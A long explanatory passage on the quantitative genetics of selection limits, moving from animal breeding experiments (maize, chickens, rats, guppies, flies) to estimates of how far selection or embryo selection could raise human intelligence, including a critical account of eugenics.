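Robertson's best-known result concerns the total gain. Chance removes an average of 1/(2*N*<sub>e</sub>) of the variation in each generation, so if selection barely changes the frequencies, each generation's gain is smaller than the last by that fraction. The gains add up to

*R* + *R*(1 − 1/2*N*<sub>e</sub>) + *R*(1 − 1/2*N*<sub>e</sub>)² + … = 2*N*<sub>e</sub> × *R*,

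where *R* is the gain in the first generation. With 50 effective parents and a first gain of 0.035 kilograms, the broilers could gain at most about 3.5 kilograms. Half of that would arrive within about 1.4*N*<sub>e</sub> generations, in this case 70.

In Robertson's paper, the limit of 2*N*<sub>e</sub> times the first gain holds for variants whose effects add up and which are under weak selection. The total can approach 4*N*<sub>e</sub> times the first gain for rare variants under strong selection, and it can go higher still for rare recessive variants, which have an effect only when an animal has two copies. Later writers often treat 2*N*<sub>e</sub> as a firm maximum despite these exceptions.

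Genetic variation often runs out before a population reaches the limit given by Robertson's formula. In the 100-gene model, with a heritability of 25 per cent and the top fifth as parents, the first generation gains about five pluses. With 50 effective parents, the formula gives a maximum total gain of nearly 500 pluses, but the animals can gain only 100. Their total gain would therefore stop at about 20 times the first generation's gain, rather than 100 times.

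When breeders can measure only a fixed number of animals, choosing fewer parents gives faster progress but loses more variants, which limits the total gain. Robertson found that breeding from the better half of the animals gives the largest total gain, though this may be far too slow for a farmer. Fruit fly experiments over fifty generations broadly agreed with his theory, since lines with more parents, or with harder selection on the same number of parents, gained more in total.

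### When animals stop responding with variation to spare

A trait can also stop changing while useful variation remains. Roberts (1966) examined two lines of mice, one selected for large size and one for small, that had stopped responding to selection. He found that the loss of all genetic variation could not explain the limit in at least one of the lines.

One possible explanation is that natural selection opposes the breeder's selection. If the largest mice are often sterile, the mice the breeder chooses leave few offspring, which offsets the selection for size. Or a variant may make mice larger when they have one copy and kill them when they have two. The breeder keeps choosing mice with one copy, but a quarter of the offspring from each pair of carriers die, so the variant never becomes universal.

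The body may also reach a physical limit. Groen Kennisnet's *Selection limits*, from a Dutch textbook on animal breeding, discusses birds that breeders had selected for low weight. Birds with genes for the lowest weight may have ended up no lighter than birds with genes for a slightly higher weight, so breeders could no longer tell which to select. Breeders could test whether genetic variation remains by selecting for higher weight again. If the birds get heavier, variation remains, and something other than its loss stopped the decline. The textbook adds that better conditions can sometimes remove a limit caused by natural selection, since an animal too weak for one environment may do well in an easier one.

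### What new mutations change

Robertson's formula includes only the variation present at the start. Hill estimates that mutations add about 0.1 percentage points of heritability in each generation. This small gain accumulates until chance removes variation as fast as mutation supplies it. If the mutations did no harm, 250 effective parents would sustain a heritability of one-third indefinitely, and 50 would sustain about 9 per cent. Many mutations harm the animals that have them, so both figures are probably too high.

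Experiments confirm that mutation can keep a trait responding to selection. *Limits to the Rate of Adaptive Substitution in Sexual Populations* notes that even genetically uniform populations respond after a delay. *Dearth of polymorphism associated with a sustained response to selection* reports that flour beetle pupae kept getting heavier through 130 generations of selection. New mutations best explain why their genetic variance declined only slightly.

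A selection limit may therefore be a period of very slow change rather than a complete stop. Large populations can also get past it more easily. Farmers raise more than 40 billion chickens a year, and Hill calculates that together these birds have over 50 new mutations at every position in their DNA. But it is hard to find the few useful ones among so many birds.

### A century of maize

The longest-running test of selective breeding began at the University of Illinois in 1896. Researchers started with one variety of maize and bred separate lines for high protein, low protein, high oil and low oil, choosing new parents each year. *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize* gives the results after 100 generations.

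| Selected for | Starting population | After 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| High protein | 8–12% | 32% |
| Low protein | 8–12% | 4% |
| High oil | 4–6% | 20% |
| Low oil | 4–6% | 1% |

The high lines ended far beyond the range of the original maize and were still responding to selection. *The Effects of Selection* (1915) reports that the high-protein line rose from 10.9 to 14.83 per cent protein in about 17 years, or 0.23 percentage points a year. Over the remaining 83 generations, its average gain was only slightly lower, at 0.21 points per generation. The low-protein line lost 0.19 points a year at first and then less than 0.05.

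The low lines stopped declining because they had almost reached the lower limits for oil and protein. *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* attributes the limit for oil to the difficulty of measuring such small amounts, and the limit for protein to physiology, presumably because a seed needs some protein to live. When researchers reversed the direction of selection at generation 48, both low lines quickly began to rise, so they still had genetic variation.

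*Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era* reports that at least 50 regions of the genome contributed to the difference between the high-oil and low-oil lines, and that none accounted for more than 2 per cent of it. Hill cites an analysis that found most of the gain came from variants in the founding population and some from mutations during the experiment. This evidence supports the breeding argument about as well as any could, although storing more oil in a kernel is a much simpler change than making a brain reason better.

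### Chickens and the price of growth

Broilers changed even faster. Researchers raised birds from a 1957 strain alongside commercial birds from 2001, on a 2001-style diet. At eight weeks the old strain weighed 0.81 kilograms and the new one 3.95. Breast meat made up 11.4 per cent of the old strain and 21.3 per cent of the new one. Comparisons on old and new feed showed that genetics accounted for at least 80 per cent of the differences.

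That implies at least 2.5 kilograms of genetic gain in 44 years, or 57 grams a year, compared with 35 grams a generation in the earlier example. If the SD in 1957 was 0.1 kilograms, that gain is 25 SD. Stephen Hsu writes in Nautilus' *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming* that breeding has moved some plants and animals by as much as 30 SD. Laboratory mice and flies have usually changed less. *Limits to artificial selection for body weight in the mouse* cites an estimate that they respond to selection for twenty or thirty generations and end with the high and low lines ten to twenty SD apart.

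Selecting chickens for a few commercial traits, including growth, weakened their legs and made them more likely to die young. Dairy cattle became less fertile when breeders selected them intensely for milk. According to Hill, selection for one trait often damages others, particularly those that matter for survival and reproduction. Many genes affect several traits, so a variant that improves one may harm another.

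But breeders repaired some of the damage by giving more weight to survival and leg quality. Both improved in broilers, and the birds still gained another 0.82 kilograms between 1991 and 2001. The chickens had not run out of genetic variation either. In one survey, commercial and fancy breeds lacked about half of the gene variants in the red jungle fowl, their wild ancestor, but body weight remains about as heritable as ever. Breeders can therefore select against drawbacks that arise from ignoring other traits, but not against those that come directly from the trait itself, such as the extra food a larger body needs.

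### Traits that level off

Alcohol resistance in fruit flies is a clear example of a trait that stopped responding to selection. In *Phenotypic and transcriptional response to selection for alcohol sensitivity*, researchers bred flies for high or low resistance, measured by how long they held on in a column of alcohol vapour before falling out. After 25 generations, the resistant lines lasted 17.6 and 19.3 minutes, the sensitive lines less than three, and the unselected lines 7.4 and 8.8. Ten more generations of selection produced almost no change.

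Racehorses are a better-known but less certain example. Breeders have selected thoroughbreds for racing since the eighteenth century, yet winning times in the big races have improved very little in recent decades. Secretariat set the Kentucky Derby record in 1973, and it still stood fifty years later. The biologist Mark Denny argued in 2008 that winning speeds in the main American races had leveled off, perhaps because horses were close to the fastest their bodies could run.

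In 1988, Gaffney and Cunningham used performance ratings and pedigrees to estimate that thoroughbreds still had plenty of heritable variation and that their genetic merit was rising, even though times in the English classics were not improving. In 2015, Sharman and Wilson analysed a much larger set of British races, including many ordinary ones, and found that horses were still getting faster, especially over short distances.

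The disagreement is partly about what a winning time measures. A jockey wins by beating the other horses, whatever the time, so a champion may run slower than it could. Times also vary with the track and the weather. Breeders don't select purely for speed, because owners also pay for stamina, soundness and a fashionable pedigree. Winning times that have stopped improving therefore can't show whether horses have reached a selection limit, a physical limit, or neither. For a proper test, breeders would have to select a large herd on timed runs alone for dozens of generations, and each thoroughbred generation takes about ten years.

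### Tryon's maze rats

Learning is harder to measure than oil content or body weight, and the best-known attempt to breed for it shows why. According to *Tolman and Tryon* (Innis, 1992), the psychologist Edward Tolman published the first study of selective breeding for maze learning in rats. His student Robert Tryon then ran the first major long-term study. Tryon counted rats' wrong turns over repeated trials in a maze with 17 junctions. He then mated the rats that made the fewest errors with each other, and did the same with those that made the most.

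After about seven generations, the "bright" and "dull" lines barely overlapped, and more than ten additional generations did little to separate them further. The rats certainly responded to selection, but researchers have since disputed what the "bright" line had become better at.

Tryon (1942) described maze learning as only one part of learning, alongside tasks such as opening puzzle boxes. In 1949 the psychologist L. V. Searle compared the two lines on a wider range of tasks. The bright rats did well in mazes much like Tryon's, but in other mazes the dull rats did as well or better. Searle concluded that the lines differed in motivation and temperament. The bright rats cared more about food, while the dull ones seemed frightened by the moving parts of the apparatus.

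*Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* suggests that the result is even narrower. A rat could solve Tryon's maze by memorising left and right turns, or perhaps by following the scent of earlier rats, and neither requires a mental map. When Tolman and his colleagues later offered a shortcut to rats from the bright and dull lines, roughly equal numbers from each took it.

Some critics suspected that the experimenters had influenced Tryon's results. In 1963 Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave students ordinary rats and told them that some were maze-bright and others maze-dull. The students' records showed the expected difference. Gizmodo describes the difference as clear, but *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an annotated list of the research, calls it small and barely significant. Such influence is unlikely to explain Tryon's results, because his maze recorded errors automatically.

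A breeder can't select for differences that a test doesn't detect, so a long programme needs harder tests as the animals improve. Heron (1941) reported on 16 generations of rats bred to be bright or dull in a maze with twelve choices, where guessing produces six errors on average. In later generations the dull rats did no better than guessing, so their scores no longer showed which of them were duller. The bright rats had room to improve, and when Heron lengthened their test to 32 trials, he could pick out better parents, and their offspring made markedly fewer errors.

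### When upbringing hides the difference

In 1958 the psychologists R. M. Cooper and John Zubek studied how much breeding mattered when rats grew up in different conditions. They took young rats from bright and dull lines bred at McGill University, separately from Tryon's, and raised some in cages full of ramps, tunnels and mirrors, and others in cages with only food and water. They then tested the rats in a set of mazes and compared their errors with those of rats raised normally.

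| Upbringing | Errors by bright rats | Errors by dull rats |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cage | 170 | 170 |
| Normal cage | 117 | 164 |
| Enriched cage | 111 | 120 |

After generations of selective breeding, the lines differed by 47 errors when the rats were raised in normal cages. The gap disappeared among rats raised in bare cages and mostly disappeared among those raised in enriched ones. The bright rats may have gained so little from enrichment because the test was too easy to show further improvement. The experiment shows that a line's advantage can depend on the conditions in which breeders selected it.

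This also affects the breeder's equation, because heritability is specific to one population in one environment. If a programme changed its animals' upbringing halfway through, *h*² could rise or fall without any change in their genes. Wahlsten (1972), in *Genetic Experiments with Animal Learning*, found similar effects of early environment across many studies. He also concluded that both general learning ability and task-specific skills matter, so Searle's result does not mean that breeding can produce only specialists.

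### Guppies with larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues bred guppies, a small tropical fish, for larger or smaller brains relative to body length, so they didn't have to choose a test of learning. Weighing a brain requires killing the fish, so they let each pair produce at least two broods before dissecting the parents and deciding which offspring to breed. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth* reports that they started with three groups of 75 pairs and, from each group, bred a large-brained line from offspring of the top quarter of parents and a small-brained line from offspring of the bottom quarter.

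The fish responded quickly. Brain size differed between the large-brained and small-brained lines by about 9 per cent after two generations and 13.6 per cent after four. For the fifth generation, *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports a difference of 15.4 per cent in brain size and 11.9 per cent in the number of neurons, while *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size in visual acuity* puts the difference in brain size at about 12.5 per cent. If the two lines moved equally far in opposite directions, the large-brained fish by then had brains only 6 to 8 per cent larger than at the start.

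In Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, large-brained females were better at learning to distinguish two symbols from four to get food. Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014), in *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task*, found that large-brained males were faster at learning the route through a maze to a female. However, in a test where the rewarded choice kept switching, brain size did not predict which learning strategy the fish used.

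The large-brained fish had several disadvantages. Their guts were smaller, by about 20 per cent in males and 8 per cent in females, and they had 19 per cent fewer young in their first brood. Kotrschal (2015) reported that large-brained females also grew more slowly for their first ten weeks and did not compensate for their smaller guts by digesting food better. But *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* found that larger brains helped females survive among predators.

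The biologists Susan Healy and Candy Rowe challenged the claim that the larger brains caused the better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) replied in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. The anthropologist Leslie Aiello, who helped develop the idea that large brains evolve at the expense of the gut, told National Geographic for *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains* that she was wary of extending the result beyond guppies and would like to see similar work in mammals. Her caution seems right, since the selected lines were still well within the range of wild guppies.

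### Flies that learn faster

In an experiment published in 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki selected fruit flies directly for learning. They could do this on a large scale because fruit flies breed in about two weeks. They offered the flies orange and pineapple jelly, with bitter quinine added to one flavour, and a few hours later offered both flavours without quinine. Flies that remembered the bitter taste avoided that flavour when laying eggs, so the researchers bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the other one. They switched the bitter flavour each generation, so an inborn liking for orange or pineapple would not help for long.

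Within 15 generations, the selected flies became clearly better than unselected flies at learning which flavour to avoid. Because the flavours alternated, this is better evidence of learning than Tryon's maze errors, although the flies had to learn only one kind of association, between a taste and a smell.

In 2003 Mery and Kawecki raised fly larvae from the fast-learning and unselected lines with competitors on a limited supply of food, and fewer of the larvae from the fast-learning lines survived. With plenty of food this disadvantage largely disappeared, consistent with the Dutch textbook's point that better conditions can lift a limit set by natural selection. Kawecki's group later found that, even when well fed, flies from the fast-learning lines had lifespans about 15 per cent shorter than those of unselected flies. The group also found that flies from lines bred for long life were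 worse at learning when young.

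## What generations of selection would do to human intelligence

As with chickens, forecasting how selection would change human intelligence requires knowing how far the chosen parents exceed the average, which breeders decide, and what share of that advantage their children inherit. That share is called the heritability, and published estimates for intelligence range from about 0.2 to 0.8.

### How heritable intelligence is

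The oldest method compares twins. Identical twins share all their gene variants, while fraternal twins share on average half of those that differ between people. If upbringing makes both kinds of twins equally alike, doubling the difference between their correlations gives the heritability. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014) lists results from six twin samples. British identical twins had a correlation of 0.67 and fraternal twins 0.43, which gives a heritability of 0.48. The Australian figures, 0.83 and 0.48, give 0.70.

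Researchers can now also work from DNA. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used data on 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry from UK Biobank, a large British medical database. Across 40 million genetic variants, some pairs of unrelated people share slightly more than others, so the team could check whether those pairs also had more similar test scores.

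A family's wealth or neighbourhood can't bias comparisons within families, because each child receives one of a parent's two copies of a gene at random. The table combines the Biobank figures with figures from earlier research, as reported in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias* (van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Heritability of intelligence |
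|---|---|
| Twins, and a related method using siblings | 0.6–0.8 |
| Pairs of relatives in UK Biobank | 0.41 |
| Whole genomes of unrelated people | 0.33 |
| Common variants only, unrelated people | about 0.2 |
| Common variants only, within families | about 0.2 |

The last two rows are low partly because they leave out rare variants. The Biobank figures are also low because the test is unreliable. It has only 13 or 14 questions, and people who take it twice get scores that correlate at about 0.6. Random error isn't inherited, so it lowers the heritability estimate. If the errors are unrelated to genes, dividing by 0.6 corrects for this and raises the whole-genome estimate from 0.33 to 0.55. The within-family estimate rises to about 0.32, which still leaves out rare variants.

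The harder disagreement is about environment, because people from the same region tend to share schools and local economies as well as ancestors. The geneticist Sasha Gusev points out in *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* that correcting for ancestry and place lowered the whole-genome estimates for education and for the reasoning test from between 48 and 61 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. The estimate for height hardly changed. Nobody knows whether those corrections were too large or too small.

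Gusev thinks twin studies overstate heritability about twofold on average. Measurement error can't explain the whole gap, because it also appears for body mass index, which can be measured accurately. Twin studies estimate the heritability of body mass index at 65 to 75 per cent, while two of the DNA methods estimate it at 29 to 34 per cent. But Gusev's average of about 0.3 covers many traits, most of them physical, and Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, complains that some readers mistook it for the heritability of IQ. *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* reports that both camps thought the whole-genome study had settled the argument but disagreed about what the answer was.

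For a breeder with a long, reliable test, 0.5 seems a reasonable working figure and 0.3 a cautious one.

### The gain over ten generations

People in the top 10 per cent for IQ average 1.755 SD above the mean, or about 26 points. If they were the only parents, the breeder's equation predicts that their children would average 13 points above the old mean at a heritability of 0.5, and 8 points at 0.3.

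Ten generations would yield less than ten times that, even if no useful variant were lost, because selection reduces genetic variance. Parents from the top tenth resemble each other more than people in general do, so their families differ less from one another. Children still differ from their siblings as much as before, because each parent passes on a random half of their genes. The genetic variance therefore falls in the first few generations and then steadies, an effect the geneticist Michael Bulmer described in 1971. At a heritability of 0.5, it settles about a quarter below its starting value.

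| Generation | Gain at *h*² = 0.5 | Gain at *h*² = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 13.2 points | 7.9 points |
| Second | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| Third | 10.6 | 6.8 |
| Tenth | 10.4 | 6.7 |
| All ten together | 108 | 68 |

Simple multiplication would give 132 and 79 points. These figures assume a very large number of variants. If there are 10,000 variants with equal effects, and their "plus" and "minus" forms start out equally common, a gain of 108 points raises the share of plus forms only from 50 per cent to about 54. With 100 variants, the same gain would raise it to about 86 per cent, and the gains would slow sharply well before the tenth generation.

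About 100 billion people have ever lived. On a bell curve, one person in 100 billion scores at least 6.7 SD above the mean, so the human record would be an IQ of about 200. At a heritability of 0.5, the one-in-a-million person would reach that level after three generations of selection and the average person after ten, or 200 to 300 years. At a heritability of 0.3, the one-in-a-million person would need five generations and the average person fifteen. These estimates assume that the IQ scale stays linear beyond anyone ever tested, which is a problematic assumption.

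Human families are also too small for such harsh selection. If only a tenth of people have children, each couple needs twenty children to keep the population steady. With four children per couple, the population would shrink to a fifth of its size every generation, and eight billion people would become about 800 after ten. To keep the population steady with four children per couple, breeders would have to use the top half as parents. The first generation would then gain 6 points at a heritability of 0.5, or 3.6 at 0.3. After ten generations, the total gains would be about 51 and 32 points, respectively.

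Governments have tried to control who has children, with terrible results. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for the improvement of human stock. In the twentieth century, American states sterilised more than 60,000 people, many of whom officials had labelled "feeble-minded", and the Supreme Court upheld the practice in 1927. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and went on to murder disabled patients. Eugenicists also claimed that differences between races were hereditary, but heritability within a population can't show that, as Hsu himself cautions. The breeding argument is only about what human genes could produce. A programme to find out would require the same coercion, but people can draw conclusions about the biology from a thought experiment without carrying it out.

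### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Hsu estimates how intelligent a person would be with the better variant at every place in the genome that affects intelligence, without modelling the generations of selection. Suppose there are *N* such places, each with two equally common variants of equal effect. As in the earlier model of animal breeding, the best genotype is then √(2*N*) genetic SD above the mean, which is 141 for 10,000 places. Genes account for only part of the spread in scores, so converting this distance to ordinary SD of the trait means multiplying it by √*h*², where *h*² is the heritability. The result is 100 SD at a heritability of 0.5, which matches Hsu's figure, and 77 SD at 0.3.

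At 6.7 SD above average, the most intelligent person who ever lived would be less than 7 per cent of the way along that range from the average to the best genotype. Even that overstates how good the person's genes were, because anyone with such an extreme score probably had luck as well. At a heritability of 0.5, the additive effects of their genes would account for only about 3.4 of the 6.7 SD.

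The figure of 10,000 variants is uncertain. Hsu's group compared pairs of people and found about 40 extra genetic differences for each SD between their scores. But two people in the sample typically differed at 261,000 of the sites tested, give or take 1,500. Averaging over thousands of people reduced that variation to between 50 and 100 differences, which was still more than the 40 they found. Hsu treats the result mainly as evidence that the number of variants is not much larger than 10,000. Larger studies have since found individual variants, and van den Berg and colleagues report 550 independent associations with common variants.

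Hsu also thinks that the variants that lower scores are mostly the rarer ones, which shortens the range. If a share *q* of all copies are minuses, the best genotype is

√*h*² × √(2*Nq* / (1 − *q*))

SD of the trait above the mean. The table uses a heritability of 0.5.

| Number of variants | Half of copies are minuses | 10% are minuses | 1% are minuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 SD | 33 SD | 10 SD |
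| 1,000 | 32 SD | 11 SD | 3 SD |

In Hsu's own worked example, there are 10,000 variants and a tenth of the copies are minuses. The average person has 1,000 minuses and one SD is about 30 minuses, so removing them all gains 33 SD, not 100. When a reader asked about this in the comments on Hsu's *Another species, an evolution beyond man* (2013), he answered that his rough formula left out some coefficients. Unequal effects would shorten the range further. If the effects followed an exponential distribution, with a few large and most small, every figure in the table would fall by about 30 per cent.

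In most of these cases, the best possible genotype would still exceed the human record. The exception is the case with 1,000 variants whose harmful versions each have a frequency of 1 per cent. The average person would then carry only 20 harmful copies, and about 15 people alive today would carry none, so the best possible genotype would already exist. But this case doesn't fit the evidence, because common variants alone account for about a fifth of the variation in test scores. Hsu's more modest claim is that some possible genotype lies as far beyond von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. By his own estimate, that requires only about 12 SD.

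### Whether the effects keep adding up

These calculations all assume that a variant that adds a tenth of an IQ point in an ordinary person adds as much in someone who already has thousands of other good variants. The assumption works well within the normal range. Hsu notes that relatives resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share, as simple addition predicts, and that cattle breeders get accurate forecasts from additive models.

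Hsu's theoretical explanation of why the effects of genetic variants nearly add up also suggests why they might stop doing so. According to Hsu, genes can interact in very nonlinear ways while differences between people remain almost linear. Suppose two rare variants interact strongly, and each has a frequency of 10 per cent. Few people have both, so the interaction adds little to the differences between people, and a geneticist who studied a million of them might conclude that the effects are additive. A genotype with an unprecedented combination of variants could expose interactions that were too rare to matter before.

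This is less of a problem if the rare variants are the harmful ones. The best genotype would then have the common variant everywhere, so there would be no interactions between rare variants, and all its versions of genes would be ones that already work together in most people. Hsu's argument is therefore more believable in the form that yields 33 SD than in the form that yields 100 SD.

Diminishing returns could still set in. In the comments on *Another species, an evolution beyond man*, Richard Seiter asked whether IQ keeps rising in step with the underlying physiology, such as nerve conduction speed. He suggested that a small departure from that pattern would not matter over 2 or 3 SD but might over 30. If each extra minus-to-plus change added only 95 per cent as much IQ as the one before, 10,000 of them would add no more than 20 times as much as the first.

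Farm experiments show that traits can move very far before this happens. Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow, who reported that the high-oil and low-oil lines of Illinois maize ended up about 32 of the original standard deviations apart. Hsu adds that wild chickens lay roughly one egg a month, while modern hens lay almost one a day. Probably no wild hen ever laid nearly that often. These traits are simpler than reasoning, but egg laying is a useful example because it requires many organs to work together.

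Selective breeding also depends less than Hsu's one-step calculation on the effects of genetic variants adding up. Breeders measure each generation as it grows up. If a variant stops helping once the others are in place, the people who carry it no longer score higher, and selection stops favouring it. Each generation must still have some useful variation, but the variants don't have to keep their original effects.

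### Variants that do other jobs

The biologist PZ Myers attacks Hsu's proposal in *Superbrains will not come out of a test tube*. He compares it to a novice trying to build the fastest possible car by choosing every part, including the seats and the steering, purely for speed. The car would be dangerous and unreliable. Myers argues that a person whose genes all favoured intelligence would have similar problems, because the same genes also build the rest of the body. He adds that 10,000 genes would be half of all human genes.

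That last point rests on a confusion between genes and variants. Several variants can lie in or near one gene. Wainschtein and colleagues found that parts of the genome that do not code for proteins account for more than four-fifths of the heritability they measured, averaged over 34 traits. Variants in those parts often change how much of a protein a cell makes, which can have a milder effect than changing the protein itself.

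The car analogy is still fair in one respect, because breeding for one trait can change others. Wainschtein and colleagues linked one variant to 14 of the 34 traits they studied. About 8 per cent of the variants they found affected at least two traits, and that share would probably rise in a larger study. Flies bred for learning lived shorter lives, and guppies bred for large brains had fewer young. But side effects can also be good. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) compared siblings and found that those whose genes predicted higher ability also had a lower risk of heart and metabolic disease. It found no substantial harmful side effects. The study used a genetic score from a commercial product and did not publish how the score was built, though a public score gave similar results.

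Siblings differ by an SD or two, so comparing them can't rule out harmful side effects at 10 SD. Small side effects would add up along with the gains. Suppose each SD of intelligence gained raised blood pressure by a twentieth of an SD. A study of siblings could easily miss that, but at 33 SD the total rise would be 1.65 SD, enough to take an average person's blood pressure above that of about 95 per cent of people. A breeder could select for health as well and accept slower progress, as chicken farmers did when their birds' legs weakened.

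Myers also asks why, if intelligence is so useful, evolution has not improved it much in the last 100,000 years. Natural selection favours traits that leave the most surviving descendants, and that may have required no more intelligence than people already had. Similarly, wild hens never evolved to lay an egg a day, because a hen can't raise 300 chicks a year. The lack of recent progress is good evidence that higher intelligence had costs or brought few extra children in past conditions, but it does little to show that a brain can't support it.

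### Repairing damage or building something new

Another worry is that people differ in intelligence mostly because some carry more genetic damage than others. Grace imagines a yard full of rocket cars that all have the same design. Some reach hundreds of miles an hour, while others barely move because of faults such as a broken fuel tank. A mechanic who repaired every fault would end up with a rocket car in perfect order, but not a faster design. Likewise, the cleverest people may have fewer harmful mutations than the rest of us, and a breeding programme that removed all such mutations might produce only an exceptionally healthy human.

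Some evidence supports this picture. Selection removes harmful mutations while new ones keep appearing, so a population always carries some. Grace argues that this balance could produce a wide spread of ability by itself. Van den Berg and colleagues found 26 genes in which very rare, damaging variants went with lower test scores, and none in which they went with higher scores. Researchers already knew that 14 of these genes cause developmental disorders. A single damaging variant in genes like these typically lowers scores by a quarter of an SD to one SD, or about 4 to 15 IQ points.

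But these variants are too rare to explain much of the difference between ordinary people. Most of the heritability that researchers can trace comes from common variants with tiny effects. Some of these may be slightly harmful mutations that selection has not yet removed. Others may be trade-offs rather than damage, such as a variant that helps memory but weakens resistance to some disease.

Even if all the variation were damage, nobody knows how intelligent an undamaged human would be. Everyone alive carries many harmful mutations, so even the fittest people don't show what a fully healthy human would be like. In Hsu's worked example, every minus is a small fault. The average person has 1,000 of them, someone at the level of the human record has about 800, and a fully healthy person, with none, would be 33 SD above the average. A reader of Grace's essay similarly suggested that the range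 of intelligence possible for a given design may well be wider than the range humans show.

Grace was writing about how quickly AI might pass through the human range, not about the limits of biology, and said in reply to another reader that AI far beyond human ability is likely. For breeding, the rocket cars suggest that the people produced would have the same basic design as we do, though they don't show that breeding would stop near the human record. Two people differ at about one DNA position in 1,000, and a human and a chimpanzee at about one in 100. Many of the changes that separate us from chimpanzees are now in every human, so a breeder has no variation there to select. Reshuffling the variation that remains might give a far better human brain, but there is no particular reason to expect a new kind of brain, which would probably need new mutations and many more than fifty generations.

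### What an IQ of 1,600 would mean

An IQ 100 SD above the mean would be 1,600. Hsu, who speaks more loosely of IQs around 1,000, doubts that such scores mean anything. In Nautilus he imagines that a person this intelligent might remember images and text almost perfectly, calculate extremely fast, picture shapes in more than three dimensions and follow several lines of thought at once. Some people have had one of these abilities. The mathematician Herman Goldstine once asked von Neumann how *A Tale of Two Cities* began, and von Neumann recited from the first chapter until Goldstine stopped him ten or fifteen minutes later. We can only guess whether one brain could have all these abilities at their best.

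Some tests avoid the problem of ranking by placing people and questions on one scale of difficulty. A commenter on *Another species, an evolution beyond man* gave figures for one such test, the Stanford–Binet. An average two-year-old scores about 435, an average sixteen-year-old about 510, and the best performer in the test makers' sample scored 592. If those figures are right, the best performer was further above the average sixteen-year-old than the sixteen-year-old was above the average two-year-old. A score of 1,000 would mean that a person could solve problems of a stated difficulty, but someone would first have to write those problems and show that they were harder than the existing ones.

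Test scores can also rise without a matching rise in intelligence. Average scores went up by as much as 30 points in the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to explain. James Flynn, the philosopher the effect is named after, observed that some skills improved greatly while others hardly changed. He argued that the correlations behind *g* hold only between people in the same social conditions. To separate genetic gains from better schooling, breeders would need to raise an unselected group in the same way as the selected one and test the two together. They would also have to check that people were improving at more than the skills tested.

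Within the range that psychologists have studied, higher scores do still go with greater achievement, even among people who are already exceptional. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth followed American children who scored in the top 1 per cent before the age of 13. According to Hsu's account in Nautilus, those in the top fifth of the group were later six times as likely to hold a patent as those in the bottom fifth. They were 18 times as likely to have a doctorate in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and almost eight times as likely to have tenure in one of those fields at a leading university. (He puts that top fifth at one in 10,000 or better, but a fifth of the top 1 per cent is normally one in 500.)

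In 1952 the psychologist Anne Roe published a study of 64 eminent scientists. Their median scores on difficult verbal and mathematical tests were about 4 SD above the population average. Both studies are evidence that extra ability still matters above a fairly ordinary level, though many people with very high scores achieve nothing remarkable. Gifted children may also get better teaching because of their scores, which would exaggerate the apparent effect of ability. Neither study provides evidence about people 10 SD above the average, because no such people exist.

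The physicist Lev Landau ranked theorists on a scale where each class had ten times the impact of the one below. He placed Einstein above everyone else, and for most of his career he ranked himself one and a half classes below Bohr and Dirac. Hsu thinks the scale could continue far beyond Einstein. Landau's scale is one physicist's opinion of his colleagues, but it illustrates how a modest difference in ability might produce an enormous difference in what someone discovers.

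### Choosing embryos instead of parents

Embryo selection applies the same genetics within a single family. A clinic fertilises several eggs, reads the embryos' DNA and implants the one with the highest predicted intelligence. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of two embryos would add about 4 IQ points, the best of ten about 11.5, and the best of a hundred about 19. The gains grow slowly because each extra embryo is less likely than the last to beat the best so far.

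Shulman and Bostrom assumed that clinics could predict additive genetic effects perfectly. At a heritability of 0.5, those effects have an SD of 7.5 points among embryos from the same parents. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 SD above the family mean, a gain of 11.5 points. In the same year, Hsu forecast a gain of 15 points or more from about ten embryos, which would require a heritability of more than 0.8 even with perfect prediction.

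Actual predictions are much weaker. *Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* reports that DNA-based scores predict up to 11 per cent of the variation in cognitive abilities among unrelated people. Part of that comes from differences between families, which don't help in choosing between siblings. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* reports a correlation of about 0.45 between scores and ability within families, after correcting for errors in the tests. With a score that good, choosing the best of ten embryos would gain about 7 IQ points.

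Repeated embryo selection could raise intelligence far faster than breeding adults. Biologists would grow stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, combine those with eggs or sperm from unrelated families, and select again. Each generation would take months instead of decades. Biologists have already produced live mice from eggs made from stem cells. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that ten rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add less than 130 IQ points, because returns would diminish.

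The DNA scores would also become less reliable as the embryos became less like the people in the original studies. The score in *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* keeps only 66 per cent of its effect in African Americans, because researchers developed it mainly from people of European ancestry. Breeders who wait for each generation to grow up can test the adults and correct their predictions. Ten rounds of selection in a laboratory would take perhaps five or ten years, but nobody would learn whether the predicted gains were real until the first children were old enough to take a test.

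## What limits a brain made of living cells

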